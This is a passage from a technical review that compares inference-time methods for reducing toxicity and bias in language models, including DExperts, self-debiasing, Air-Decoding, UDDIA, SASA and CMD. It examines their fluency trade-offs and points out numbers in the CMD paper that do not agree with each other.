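| Race or colour | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 61.9 | 73.0 → 58.7 |
| Occupation | 59.9 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 51.2 | 66.9 → 64.5 |
| Age | 55.2 → 48.3 | 55.2 → 57.5 | 71.3 → 64.4 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |
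| All pairs | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |

Overall bias fell in all three models, and it fell most in RoBERTa. Schick and colleagues suspect this is because RoBERTa was trained on more biased web text and could therefore detect such text better. However, six of the 27 individual results got worse, and bias about sexual orientation increased in every model.

Their explanation is that both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory. One pair contains the claim that gay men can't be trusted and the same claim about straight men. Both fit the description of discrimination by sexual orientation, so self-debiasing may penalise either one, and which one ends up more likely has little to do with the stereotype. Some categories also have only a few dozen pairs. In a category of 60, three pairs can move the score by five points, so the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

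Schick and colleagues measured the side effects of self-debiasing on RoBERTa by hiding the words of Wikipedia text one at a time and computing a perplexity from the model's predictions. Perplexity rose on average from 8.6 to 9.7 at λ = 50, an increase of 13%. At λ = 10 it rose only to 8.8, and the overall bias score still fell from 65.5 to 61.7, more than half the improvement at λ = 50.

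## Experiments that vary the strength of steering

Testing a single value of α shows how much that strength of steering reduces fluency, but not whether slightly stronger steering would reduce it a little more or ruin the text. Liu and colleagues therefore varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 when steering sentiment, and measured fluency on 1,000 neutral prompts. Perplexity rose gradually as the text became more positive or more negative, and they describe the trade-off as smooth. They suggest that users could choose a high α for an aggressive marketing pitch and a lower one for a friendly chatbot. They used 3.2 and −3.2 in their main tests because the curve flattens near those values.

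DExperts reports a similar curve for toxicity, with α between 1.0 and 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts. Both curves end only 0.2 above the strength used in the main tests, so they don't show whether fluency drops suddenly at higher values.

### Attribute collapse

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Air-Decoding* that, with methods of this kind, fluency falls rapidly once the strength of steering passes a critical value, until the text is unusable. They call this "attribute collapse" and blame an imbalance between words that express the desired attribute, such as "good", and words that hold a sentence together, such as "of".

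Their formula differs from that of DExperts. They train a positive and a negative version of GPT-2 and use the two to calculate how likely the text is to be positive if it continues with a given token. For the first new token, this weight is

w = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

and the steered probability is proportional to the base probability times w^ω, where ω is the strength. For later tokens, P⁺ and P⁻ become products over the whole continuation so far. Unlike the ratio in DExperts, w can't exceed 1, so the two methods' strengths are on different scales. Zhong and colleagues use an ω of 140 for sentiment.

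In their example, "of" is a natural word to follow the prompt "The painting" and "good" is not, but the positive model is ten times as likely as the negative one to write "good". Their correction replaces each probability p with −1/ln p before calculating the weight.

| | P⁺ | P⁻ | Weight | P⁺ corrected | P⁻ corrected | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.434 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
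| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.46 |

"Good" still has the higher weight after the correction, but by a factor of 1.45 instead of 2.4.

The example illustrates the imbalance well, but it doesn't explain how the correction can work at the paper's strength of ω = 140. Raised to that power, a factor of 1.45 becomes more than 10²², so the model would still choose "good" over "of" every time. With these numbers, the correction has the same effect as lowering ω from 140 to about 58.

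The correction also restrains rare words the most, and these are the words whose ratios are least reliable. Without it, a word with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 gets the same weight as "good", 0.909, because the ratio is ten in both cases. With the correction, the rare word's weight is only 0.556. Restraining rare words may be why the correction helps, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave the fundamental reason for its success to future research.

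The researchers measured how the correction affects word choice. At each step, they took the 200 most probable tokens in the steered distribution and counted how many were also in the top 200 of both the base model and the attribute weights. At high strength, about 10% of the tokens were in both lists with the correction and 1% without it. Without the correction, most of the candidate words suited the sentiment but were unlikely under the base model.

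The loss of fluency depended on the training text as well as on the strength of steering. With fewer than 500 training texts for each attribute model, perplexity kept rising with ω even with the correction, and it stayed stable only with more than 1,000. Without the correction, fluency fell less when steering topic than when steering sentiment. The researchers suspect this is because the news articles used for training were better balanced.

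### How DExperts did in the same tests

Zhong and colleagues also compared their method with DExperts, using GPT-2 Medium as the base model for both. For sentiment, the models wrote 50 positive and 50 negative texts for each of 15 short prompts. For toxicity, they wrote 20 texts for each of 203 prompts from the "challenging" subset, from which the researchers had removed toxic prompts. Three annotators rated 100 texts per task on a scale from 1 to 5.

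| Task and method | Success at steering | Output perplexity | Fluency rating | Topicality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: DExperts, α = 2.4 | 94.7% correct | 51.99 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Sentiment: Air-Decoding | 96.8% correct | 26.66 | 3.96 | 3.85 |
| Toxicity: DExperts, α = 0.9 | 0.200 average toxicity | 58.06 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| Toxicity: Air-Decoding | 0.185 average toxicity | 48.29 | 3.56 | 3.74 |

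For sentiment, DExperts had almost twice the perplexity and a fluency rating nearly a point lower. On the annotators' scale, 3 means a few grammatical errors that don't hinder understanding, and 4 means correct but slightly less smooth. The difference is substantial, but with an average rating of 3.02, most of the DExperts texts can't have been incoherent.

Some DExperts texts clearly became repetitive. One began with "The book sucks" and soon consisted almost entirely of variations on "waste of time" and "stupid". Zhong and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it shows that DExperts can fail in this way, but not how often.

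For toxicity, the difference in fluency was much smaller, at 0.2 points, and DExperts ran at less than half the strength Liu and colleagues used. Its perplexity was still higher than in the sentiment test. The prompts probably explain much of this, since a model that Zhong and colleagues had only lightly adapted to non-toxic text had a perplexity of 92.20 on them.

Neither comparison includes unsteered GPT-2, so we cannot calculate how much fluency DExperts lost. Perplexity may also overstate Air-Decoding's fluency, because its texts were less varied and less varied text tends to be more predictable. In the sentiment test, its Dist-3 fell from 0.844 at ω = 10 to 0.785 at ω = 140, while DExperts scored 0.85. Air-Decoding also got better fluency ratings, though, so it probably did write better text. The topicality ratings are harder to interpret because the instructions for the top score described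 fluency by mistake.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The smooth curves of Liu and colleagues and the collapse that Zhong and colleagues describe come from different experiments. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength only for their own models. They ran DExperts at one strength per task, 2.4 and 0.9, both lower than the strengths Liu and colleagues used. If strength alone had caused the poor result at 2.4, the original experiments at 3.2 should have produced even worse text.

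Sampling may explain more of the difference than steering strength does. Liu and colleagues kept only the base model's 90% nucleus, which shrinks to a single token when that token has at least 90% of the probability. Zhong and colleagues kept the top 200 tokens at every step, so steering could still promote 199 alternatives. Zhong and colleagues' own method doesn't truncate the base model's distribution before combining it with the attribute weights, which allowed the steered text to move so far from the base model's likely outputs. Their texts were also 50 tokens long instead of 20, which left more room for repetitive loops.

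Single texts may also change suddenly even if the average changes smoothly. The α at which an unlikely token overtakes likelier ones varies with the token and prompt, so the texts change at different values of α, and many small jumps averaged over 1,000 prompts look like a smooth curve.

The two accounts therefore don't contradict each other, but neither establishes a critical strength for DExperts. Surana and colleagues needed a lower α for GPT-2 Small in their replication, which suggests that steering becomes harmful at a lower strength when the base model is weaker.

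If strong steering reduces fluency, it might help to steer strongly only where the text needs it, instead of keeping α or λ constant. Three newer methods use other rules for when or how much to correct.

### UDDIA: correcting single tokens or rewriting the text

In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) argue that methods such as self-debiasing harm fluency because they ignore the context. Their method, UDDIA, changes a small set of the model's parameters, the constants added inside each layer, while the model writes. It changes them differently for social bias and for toxicity.

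For bias, a trigger determines at each token whether UDDIA intervenes. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with the words typical of each group, such as men and women. If the probabilities are closer to one group's words than to the other's by more than a set threshold, UDDIA adjusts the constants until the difference is small enough. Yang and colleagues tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, with prompts such as "The woman worked as". Perplexity rose from 11.35 to 12.66 with UDDIA and to 18.60 with self-debiasing at λ = 60. UDDIA also reduced bias more on their overall measures.

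Self-debiasing did even worse on another measure of quality, the share of test items on which a model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. It scored 49%, about the same as guessing, while unsteered GPT-2 scored 69% and UDDIA 72%. This is much worse than the results Schick and colleagues reported, although the test measures how a model ranks given sentences, not the quality of the text it writes.

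UDDIA differs from self-debiasing in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show that context is the reason. In a better test, Yang and colleagues removed the part of UDDIA that takes context into account. This part compares how strongly a word is associated with a group on its own and in its sentence. Without it, perplexity rose only from 12.27 to 12.75, while the overall measure of bias in the generated text rose from 2.13 to 3.06. Taking context into account therefore helped to reduce bias but made little difference to fluency, which is weak support for the claim that steered text is less fluent because steering ignores context.

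To reduce toxicity, UDDIA corrects every token and then checks the perplexity of the finished text. If it is above a threshold, the method writes the whole continuation again with a weaker correction, changing the constants in fewer layers. If no version passes, it keeps the most fluent one. Yang and colleagues also tried correcting a token only when a classifier's estimate of toxicity was high enough. They compared the options on 1,000 prompts with five continuations each.

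| Version of UDDIA | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every token, no check | 4.0% | 47.08 |
| Correct only when the trigger fires | 14.3% | 37.57 |
| Correct every token, check the whole text | 4.3% | 22.40 |

This is the most direct test here of whether constant correction reduces fluency. Correcting only some tokens lowered perplexity by a fifth, so unnecessary corrections probably do some harm. But toxicity more than tripled, and users could get a similar trade-off by lowering the strength for every token. Yang and colleagues suggest that toxic content often extends over many tokens and that their classifier is too unreliable to decide which tokens to correct.

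Checking the whole text worked far better, which fits the idea that choosing one token at a time is part of the problem. On the 10,000 non-toxic prompts used for DExperts, the method produced a perplexity of 22.64, lower than the 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can become less toxic and more fluent at once. However, the method selects texts by perplexity, which is also the measure used to judge its success.

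Their human ratings don't support an actual gain in fluency. On a scale from 1 to 5, unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.86, UDDIA 3.77 and DExperts 3.71. UDDIA and DExperts differ far more in perplexity, at 22.64 and 32.41 respectively. The ratings also suggest that DExperts loses only a little fluency on harmless prompts. UDDIA was less effective than DExperts at removing toxicity, with a toxicity probability of 18.9% against 12.8%, and slower, at 0.70 seconds per token against 0.10.

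### SASA: judging each candidate in its context

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SASA, which has no trigger. It corrects every token with a constant strength, β, but the size of the correction for each candidate token depends on the whole text with that candidate added.

Ko and colleagues ran about two million internet comments with toxicity labels through the model and recorded its internal representation of each. They calculated the boundary that best separates the toxic comments from the others. During writing, the method appends each candidate token to the text so far and measures which side of the boundary the result falls on and how far from it. It turns these distances into numbers that add up to 1, multiplies them by β and adds them to the logits. If all candidates are equally far from the boundary, the steering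 has no effect.

In one example, an angry prompt ends with "I wish you". The base model gives "die" a probability of 3%, among about twenty other candidates, and SASA reduces it to 0.3%.

Ko and colleagues varied β over a wide range, using the 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

| β | GPT-2 Large: toxicity probability | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: toxicity probability | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
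| Unsteered | 19.1% | 6.62 | 19.0% | 5.14 |
| 10 | 11.7% | 7.50 | 13.8% | 5.83 |
| 50 | 3.6% | 10.16 | 5.4% | 7.01 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 11.12 | 3.5% | 7.34 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11.94 | 2.3% | 7.54 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 12.12 | 2.1% | 7.59 |

Most of the rise in SASA's perplexity comes at low β, and fluency does not collapse at higher values. Increasing β from 100 to 500 raises perplexity by only about 9% for GPT-2 and 3% for Llama-2. This is probably because SASA changes the scores only of tokens in the base model's nucleus. Once the least toxic of these is almost certain to be chosen, a higher β can't change much, and the chosen token is still plausible under the base model. DExperts truncates in the same way, so its perplexity might also level off at very high α, but Liu and colleagues didn't test values high enough to find out.

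SASA judges the text as a whole, but its output still became less fluent. Perplexity rose by 83% for GPT-2 at the strongest setting and by 48% for Llama-2. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which adds the scores of a separate model trained to recognise toxicity, did slightly better with GPT-2. It reached a toxicity probability of 1.2% at a perplexity of 10.05, whereas SASA had a higher perplexity, 11.12, even at a toxicity probability of 2.2%.

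Ko and colleagues also list a perplexity of 32.41 for DExperts, much higher than SASA's, but the two scores can't be on the same scale. The DExperts figure comes from the 2021 paper, where unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 25.45, not the 6.62 that Ko and colleagues report. Relative to the unsteered score in each paper, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, while SASA raised it by 68% at about the same toxicity probability. This comparison isn't reliable either, because the two papers evidently calculated perplexity differently, but it removes the reason to think that SASA is more fluent.

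On the challenging prompts, SASA lowered Llama-2's toxicity probability from 97.4% to 44.7%, and perplexity rose by 36%, from 5.28 to 7.20. With GPT-2 Large, SASA reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.267 on these prompts, while self-debiasing reached 0.380 at a similar perplexity of about 15.

The clearest sign that context matters is an experiment by Ko and colleagues, who added a ban on 403 words to SASA. Unlike the rest of the method, the ban is the same in every context. Expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66. Part of this rise may come from the prompts, since many of them lead so directly to a swear word that the scoring model gives any other continuation a low probability.

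### CoGATE: ignoring an uncertain expert

Hu and colleagues developed CoGATE to improve CoSec+, a method for writing secure computer code. They criticise DExperts and similar methods for relying on ratios even when the expert's predictions are uncertain.

CoSec+ shows this problem in an extreme form. A small expert trained on secure code proposes each token, and the method accepts the proposal if the base model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the expert's. A lower probability from the expert therefore makes the token easier to accept. If the base model gives a token 1%, the method rejects it when the expert gives it 50% (a ratio of 0.02) but accepts it when the expert gives it only 2% (a ratio of 0.5).

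CoGATE lets the expert propose a token only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise the base model writes alone. Hu and colleagues measured confidence either by the probability of the expert's top choice or by entropy, which reflects how widely the expert spreads its probability. They tested six code models. In three of them, CoSec+ had reduced the share of programs that worked at the first attempt:

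| Model | Unsteered | CoSec+ | CoGATE, top choice | CoGATE, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6.1B | 17.0% | 14.0% | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| StarCoder-7B | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 68.2% | 73.2% | 70.9% |

Both versions of the gate fully repaired the damage for Qwen, only the entropy version did so for CodeGen, and neither did for StarCoder. The gate helped more consistently on a harder benchmark that requires code to both work and be secure. With ten attempts per task, Qwen's score on this benchmark rose from 44.2% under CoSec+ to 49.4% with one gate and 56.8% with the other.

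Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of single interventions. They stopped StarCoder-7B partway through a program, then completed the program 25 times with the expert intervening at that point and 25 times without. With a threshold of 0.1 on the expert's top choice, intervention made the programs worse on average. Results were best with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and above 0.9 the expert hardly ever intervened. This is good evidence that guidance from an uncertain expert can do harm.

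The gate mattered most when sampling was more random. For CodeGen-6.1B, CoSec+ and CoGATE scored within a point of each other at a temperature of 0.4, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, CoSec+ dropped to 26.8% while CoGATE stayed at about 38%. Liu and colleagues also used a temperature of 1, so the same kind of noise could affect DExperts.

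The remedy is less clearly suited to DExperts. The flaw in CoSec+ doesn't carry over directly, because a lower expert probability makes a token less likely in DExperts, not more. Low confidence also means something different in ordinary prose. After "My neighbour is a", even an excellent expert might give its first choice only 5%, because so many words fit. A threshold of 0.6 would switch off steering there, where the model could still choose a harmless word over an insult.

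## Experiments with toxic prompts

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts against toxicity using only harmless prompts, which meant that much of the text needed little correction. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also tested it on toxic prompts and concluded that methods like DExperts damage a text because they neglect its context. Their paper, last revised in October 2024, is the main source for that explanation.

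### Why a toxic prompt is harder

A language model learns to write text that matches its context, while detoxification methods are designed to make the text safe. A continuation of a harmless prompt can easily do both. But Tang and colleagues argue that the text that best matches an abusive prompt is often abusive too, so a method that steers only toward safe output will drift away from the prompt. They expect methods that change the output probabilities, such as DExperts and GeDi, to produce safe text that fits the prompt badly, and further training on clean text to produce text that fits well but is still toxic.

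The conflict is probably weaker than this suggests, because a continuation can stay on the subject without copying the tone. "You're a complete idiot and I" can be followed by "never want to work with you again", which is coherent and adds no further insult. People often finished toxic openings harmlessly in the sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, although a language model may give those endings a low probability.

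The models in DExperts do take the prompt as input, so Tang and colleagues' description most closely matches a correction that doesn't adjust for how likely the prompt makes an offensive word.

### Masking the toxic parts of a prompt

To test how much the prompt matters, Tang and colleagues used Perspective API to find the toxic parts of each prompt and replaced them with a mask symbol, starting with the most toxic. They varied the prompts' toxicity by masking more or less of the text. GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Alpaca 7B (a Llama model trained to follow instructions) then continued the prompts.

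More toxic original prompts led to more toxic continuations. Masking the prompts greatly reduced the toxicity of the continuations and improved their quality. This is good evidence that much of the toxicity comes from the prompt, and that a cleaner prompt leaves less toxicity for a detoxification method to remove.

This is weaker evidence about why DExperts harms the text. Testing that would require measuring how much worse DExperts' text is than the unsteered model's, on both the original and the masked prompts. If the gap were much smaller on the masked prompts, the conflict with the prompt would be a likely cause. An improvement in both models would only show that masked prompts are easier to continue.

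Tang and colleagues used semantic similarity to measure whether a continuation fits its prompt. A separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares them. Toxic continuations of toxic prompts scored higher because they resembled the toxic part of the prompt, so a high score can be a bad sign, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A method that removes insults will lose similarity even if it stays on topic, so the low scores of DExperts and GeDi may partly reflect their success in removing toxicity.

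### How CMD cleans the prompt

CMD (Context-aware Model self-Detoxification) trains a model to find the toxic part of a prompt, rewrite it, and continue from the clean version.

Tang and colleagues first checked whether models could do this without training, by showing them a few worked examples. GPT-2 XL found 0.23% of the toxic segments, Llama 2 found 3.76% and Alpaca found 9.08%. When told where the segments were, the models removed the toxicity in 41% to 78% of cases, but they changed much more of the wording than necessary. Tang and colleagues therefore used other tools to make training examples:

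1. A classifier, which they trained on 10,000 internet comments, scores short segments of the prompt while taking the whole text into account. Segments that score 0.3 or more are replaced by a mask.
2. A gap-filling model called GENIUS writes new words in place of the masks. It gets up to five attempts to produce a version that is non-toxic and close in meaning to the original. If all of them fail, the example is thrown away.
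3. The model that is going to be trained writes several continuations of the clean prompt. Perspective API scores them, and the least toxic one becomes the continuation to imitate. Toxic ones serve as negative examples.

They then joined the steps into a single text, made up of the original prompt, the masked version, the rewritten version and the continuation, in that order. For a harmless prompt, the text contains only the prompt, a statement that the context is safe, and the continuation. The model learns to write the whole sequence, so it can be used without the other tools. However, writing the intermediate steps before the continuation takes extra time.

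Training GPT-2 XL in this way added only 2.5 million parameters to its 1.6 billion. The training objective has two parts. The first rewards the model for predicting the example text, as in ordinary training. The second, a contrastive loss, pushes its output towards the safe continuation and away from the toxic ones:

loss = −ln(exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)))

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of its own output and of the safe continuation, and s₁ to sₙ are the similarities to the toxic ones. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the only toxic continuation has a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.60. If that similarity drops to 0, the loss falls to 0.37. Tang and colleagues found that leaving this part out made the output more toxic, and that including it affected text quality only slightly.

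### The main results

Tang and colleagues built their own versions of DExperts and GeDi for GPT-2 XL. Each method generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. The table gives toxicity on toxic prompts from both the final version of the paper and an earlier one, and output perplexity from the final version.

| Method | Toxicity probability, final version | Toxicity probability, earlier version | Output perplexity |
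|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 80.5% | 16.4% | 41.29 |
| DExperts | 56.1% | 2.1% | 65.90 |
| GeDi | 3.5% | 1.3% | 200.12 |
| CMD | 17.0% | 1.0% | 30.38 |

In the final version, DExperts raises perplexity by 60%, more than twice the 27% that Liu and colleagues found on harmless prompts, and more than half of the toxic prompts still get at least one toxic continuation. GeDi removes nearly all the toxicity, but its perplexity is almost five times that of the unsteered model. CMD greatly reduces toxicity and has a lower perplexity than GPT-2 XL itself.

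If these numbers are right, DExperts works much worse on toxic prompts than its original test suggested. Several of them are doubtful, however.

### Numbers that don't fit together

The two columns for toxicity differ too much to measure the same thing. The earlier one can't be toxicity probability as the paper defines it, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. On toxic prompts, the earlier version gives unsteered GPT-2 XL an expected maximum toxicity of 0.70. If only 16.4% of the prompts had a continuation scoring above 0.5, that average could be at most

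0.164 × 1 + 0.836 × 0.5 = 0.58

The earlier figures look more like the share of all continuations that were toxic. On non-toxic prompts, the corresponding figure for GPT-2 XL is 2.59%. That is about the rate per continuation that would produce the 48% toxicity probability Gehman and colleagues measured for GPT-2. A change in the calculation could therefore explain most of the difference between the versions, but not all of it, because the perplexity of DExperts also changed, from 73.58 to 65.90, while the other three perplexities stayed the same.

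GeDi's figures are still inconsistent in the final version. Its expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts is 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With that average and spread, at least 58% of the prompts must have a continuation that scores above 0.5, but the table lists 3.5%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, so the comparison can't establish that GeDi is safer than CMD, or how much safety it gains in exchange for its very high perplexity.

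It is also unclear which prompts the perplexity scores apply to. According to the text, the test set had 9,000 toxic prompts and 1,000 safe ones, but the results for the full set only make sense if those numbers were swapped. Unsteered GPT-2 XL has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.70 on toxic prompts, 0.37 on safe ones and 0.40 overall. With 10% toxic prompts the overall figure would be 0.403, and with 90% it would be 0.667. The other methods' scores fit 10% too. Tang and colleagues also say their ratio matches the original dataset, but about 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic, so neither 10% nor 90% matches.

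This matters because *CMD* reports only one perplexity for each method. If that figure covers the full set and nine prompts in ten were harmless, the 60% rise for DExperts comes mostly from harmless prompts. It would then be weak evidence about the effect of toxic prompts, and it would conflict with the much smaller rise in the original test. The settings for DExperts could be one reason for the conflict. The public code for *CMD* includes instructions for building the training data and training the model, but not for running DExperts or GeDi, so it is hard to check whether those methods had suitable settings.

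### Whether neglect of context explains the loss

The higher perplexity of DExperts could have many causes, but the other methods in the comparison help narrow them down. SGEAT, Wang and colleagues' method, trains a model on its own least toxic text and does nothing to make its output consistent with a toxic prompt. In the earlier version of the paper, its perplexity was 32.98, almost as low as CMD's and well below that of unsteered GPT-2 XL. Further training seems to lower perplexity whether or not a method includes special handling of the context.

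The fifth method tested was ToxicReversal, which Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*. It needs no training and reverses a toxic direction inside the model's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. Tang and colleagues class it with DExperts and GeDi as an intervention in the output, but in the earlier version it raised perplexity by only 12%, while toxicity on toxic prompts fell by about half. So changing a model while it writes doesn't always damage fluency as much as DExperts and GeDi did here, though a gentler method may also reduce toxicity less.

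Another experiment in the earlier version comes closer to isolating the effect of a clean prompt. Tang and colleagues cleaned the prompts with separate tools and had a model without CMD training continue them. When GENIUS filled the gaps, perplexity was 44.58, slightly higher than the 41.29 of unsteered GPT-2 XL on the original prompts. When a paraphrasing tool rewrote the prompts, perplexity was 32.84. Toxicity fell in both cases, but by less than with CMD. Cleaning a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee more fluent text, and the effect depends heavily on how the prompt is rewritten.

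The training text also strongly affects perplexity. When Tang and colleagues replaced their own training examples with ones written by ChatGPT, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B after training fell from 46.07 to 28.92, although the model learned the same steps. They attribute the drop to the higher quality of ChatGPT's writing. A method's perplexity can therefore change by more than a third without any change in how it treats the context.

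CMD had another advantage in this comparison. Tang and colleagues used perplexity to select 10,000 of its training examples and Perspective API to choose the continuations it should imitate, then judged the methods by the same two measures. The test prompts were separate from the training prompts, but this training still favours CMD over methods that weren't trained on such examples.

### What the raters and a grammar classifier found

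Human ratings avoid some of these problems. Nine annotators compared pairs of continuations on two questions, and for each question they could pick one continuation or call a tie. Tang and colleagues call the questions "coherence" and "consistency", but they use "coherence" to mean fluency and "consistency" to mean how well the text fits the prompt, which is usually called coherence.

| CMD against DExperts | Preferred CMD | Preferred DExperts | Tie |
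|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, final version | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| Fit with the prompt, final version | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Fluency, earlier version | 51% | 9% | 40% |
| Fit with the prompt, earlier version | 58% | 7% | 35% |

The second row matters most for the claim about context. If DExperts neglected the prompt and CMD respected it, raters should have preferred CMD most clearly on this question. They did in the earlier version, but in the final version the two methods are almost equal. Even if all the judgements were independent, it would take about 3,000 comparisons to distinguish a split of 37% to 34% from chance.

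The raters compared DExperts with CMD and not with unsteered GPT-2 XL, so we can't conclude from this that DExperts is as coherent as an ordinary model. CMD may also have been at a disadvantage, because it continues a rewritten prompt and the interface showed raters a single prompt above the two texts. If that was the original prompt, some of CMD's continuations would have seemed out of place. Still, the final ratings are much stronger evidence that DExperts is less fluent than CMD than that it strays from the prompt.

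The loss of fluency doesn't seem to consist mainly of broken grammar. DExperts scored 74.71% on a grammar classifier and unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 75.11%, a negligible difference beside the 60% rise in perplexity. Such a classifier wouldn't detect grammatical nonsense, but the scores show that DExperts didn't often produce ungrammatical jumbles of words.

One published example shows how the measures can diverge. The prompt is "He told me it was a piece of shit and that he was disgusted". DExperts continues with "with it", which completes the sentence well, and then with "Scroll down for video", a line from a news website. GeDi continues with a string of words about PlayStation. CMD first changes the prompt to "he told me it was a piece of item that he was disgusted" and then adds "with and that he thought it was inappropriate". Tang and colleagues present the example as evidence for CMD,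 but DExperts' first two words fit the prompt better than anything CMD wrote.

### What the comparison leaves out

Tang and colleagues didn't test self-debiasing, but an earlier version of the SASA paper, *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), reports results for it on the "challenging" prompts. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 97.6%, and self-debiasing reduced it to 39.4%, 27.7% and 24.3% as λ increased. Output perplexity rose from 6.88 to 14.3, 21.6 and 23.5.

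This is a far larger increase than the 22% that Schick and colleagues found at their strongest setting. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, whereas the newer test scored the text that the model wrote after difficult prompts. The prompts may account for part of the increase, but its size is a reason to doubt that self-debiasing has almost no side effects when prompts are difficult.

A direct test of the explanation would measure how much each method makes the output depend on the prompt. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) did this for two kinds of training, using feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One group of models had been fine-tuned on counter-narratives, which are replies that argue against hateful statements. The other had been detoxified with reinforcement learning, which rewards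 a model for good outputs. Toxicity fell by similar amounts in both groups, but they differed in how much they relied on the prompt, so prompt dependence can't be inferred from toxicity scores. Scalena and colleagues didn't test DExperts, GeDi or self-debiasing.

### Answering the prompt or replacing it

CMD changes a toxic prompt so that a safe continuation doesn't conflict with it. This is harmless when the toxic words add only emphasis. One training example begins with a question addressed to "you motherf*ckers", and the rewritten version is "What are you going to do about the". Almost any continuation of the rewritten version would also fit the original.

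In other cases the toxic words are what the sentence is about. If a user writes "The manager was dismissed because he had called a colleague a", followed by a slur, removing the slur removes the reason for the dismissal. A continuation may then be fluent and relevant to the clean version but fail to answer what the user wrote. Tang and colleagues object to refusing toxic prompts because refusals are unhelpful in mediation or conflict resolution, but removing the toxic words can be unhelpful there too, since a mediator often needs to deal with the exact words that caused the conflict.

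In one example from the first stage of their work, with the original LLaMA 7B, the prompt is the start of a question, "When are they going to get those", followed by an obscene insult. The trained model reduces this to "when are they going to get it", then generates a statement that the new prompt doesn't have enough context and writes no continuation. The result is like the refusals that CMD was meant to avoid, but a toxicity test would count it as perfectly safe.

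The models trained in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites toxic text in the training data instead of the prompt, also gave shorter responses to toxic prompts, and sometimes empty ones. A comparison of toxicity and perplexity should therefore include how often each method produced a real continuation.

Researchers who study rewriting as a separate task check whether the meaning survives. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), a competition in nine languages, judged rewritten sentences separately on style, preservation of content and fluency. Tang and colleagues did measure how similar the rewritten prompts were to the originals. CMD scored 85.71, compared with 74.51 and 72.95 for the two sets of separate tools. CMD's average is good, but it doesn't show how often a rewrite lost a crucial detail.

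A model can take account of a toxic context without rewriting it. Qian and Yan (2022), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, control both the toxicity of a reply and its stance towards the previous message. Stance matters because toxicity scores can miss a reply such as "Yes, you're absolutely right", which contains no offensive words but is harmful in response to a racist remark. In a conversation, the model can disagree with the user's words while leaving them intact. Autocompletion is harder because the model has to continue in the user's own voice. Continuing a cleaner prompt then amounts to editing what the user has already written, and whether the result is a good continuation depends on whether the user wanted their text edited.

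## Tests by other teams and on larger models

Most researchers who test DExperts or self-debiasing are also presenting a rival method, so they have little reason to tune the older ones well. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five ways of reducing bias without proposing one of their own. They concluded that self-debiasing was the strongest, with little harm to a model's ability to predict text.

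### Self-debiasing in a survey of five techniques

The survey covered BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and the smallest GPT-2. Two of the other techniques train the model further, one on Wikipedia sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, and the other with more of the network randomly switched off. The remaining two, INLP and SentenceDebias, remove the parts of a model's internal representations that carry information about gender, race or religion. For self-debiasing, Meade and colleagues used the original code and descriptions of text that discriminates against people because of one of these attributes.

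They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and a similar test called StereoSet. Each StereoSet item is a sentence with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is ___", and three words to fill it: a stereotype ("Mexican"), an alternative ("American") and an unrelated word ("computer"). The bias score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the alternative. A score of 50 means the model favors neither overall. The table gives scores before and after self-debiasing.

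| Bias | StereoSet, BERT | StereoSet, GPT-2 | CrowS-Pairs, BERT | CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
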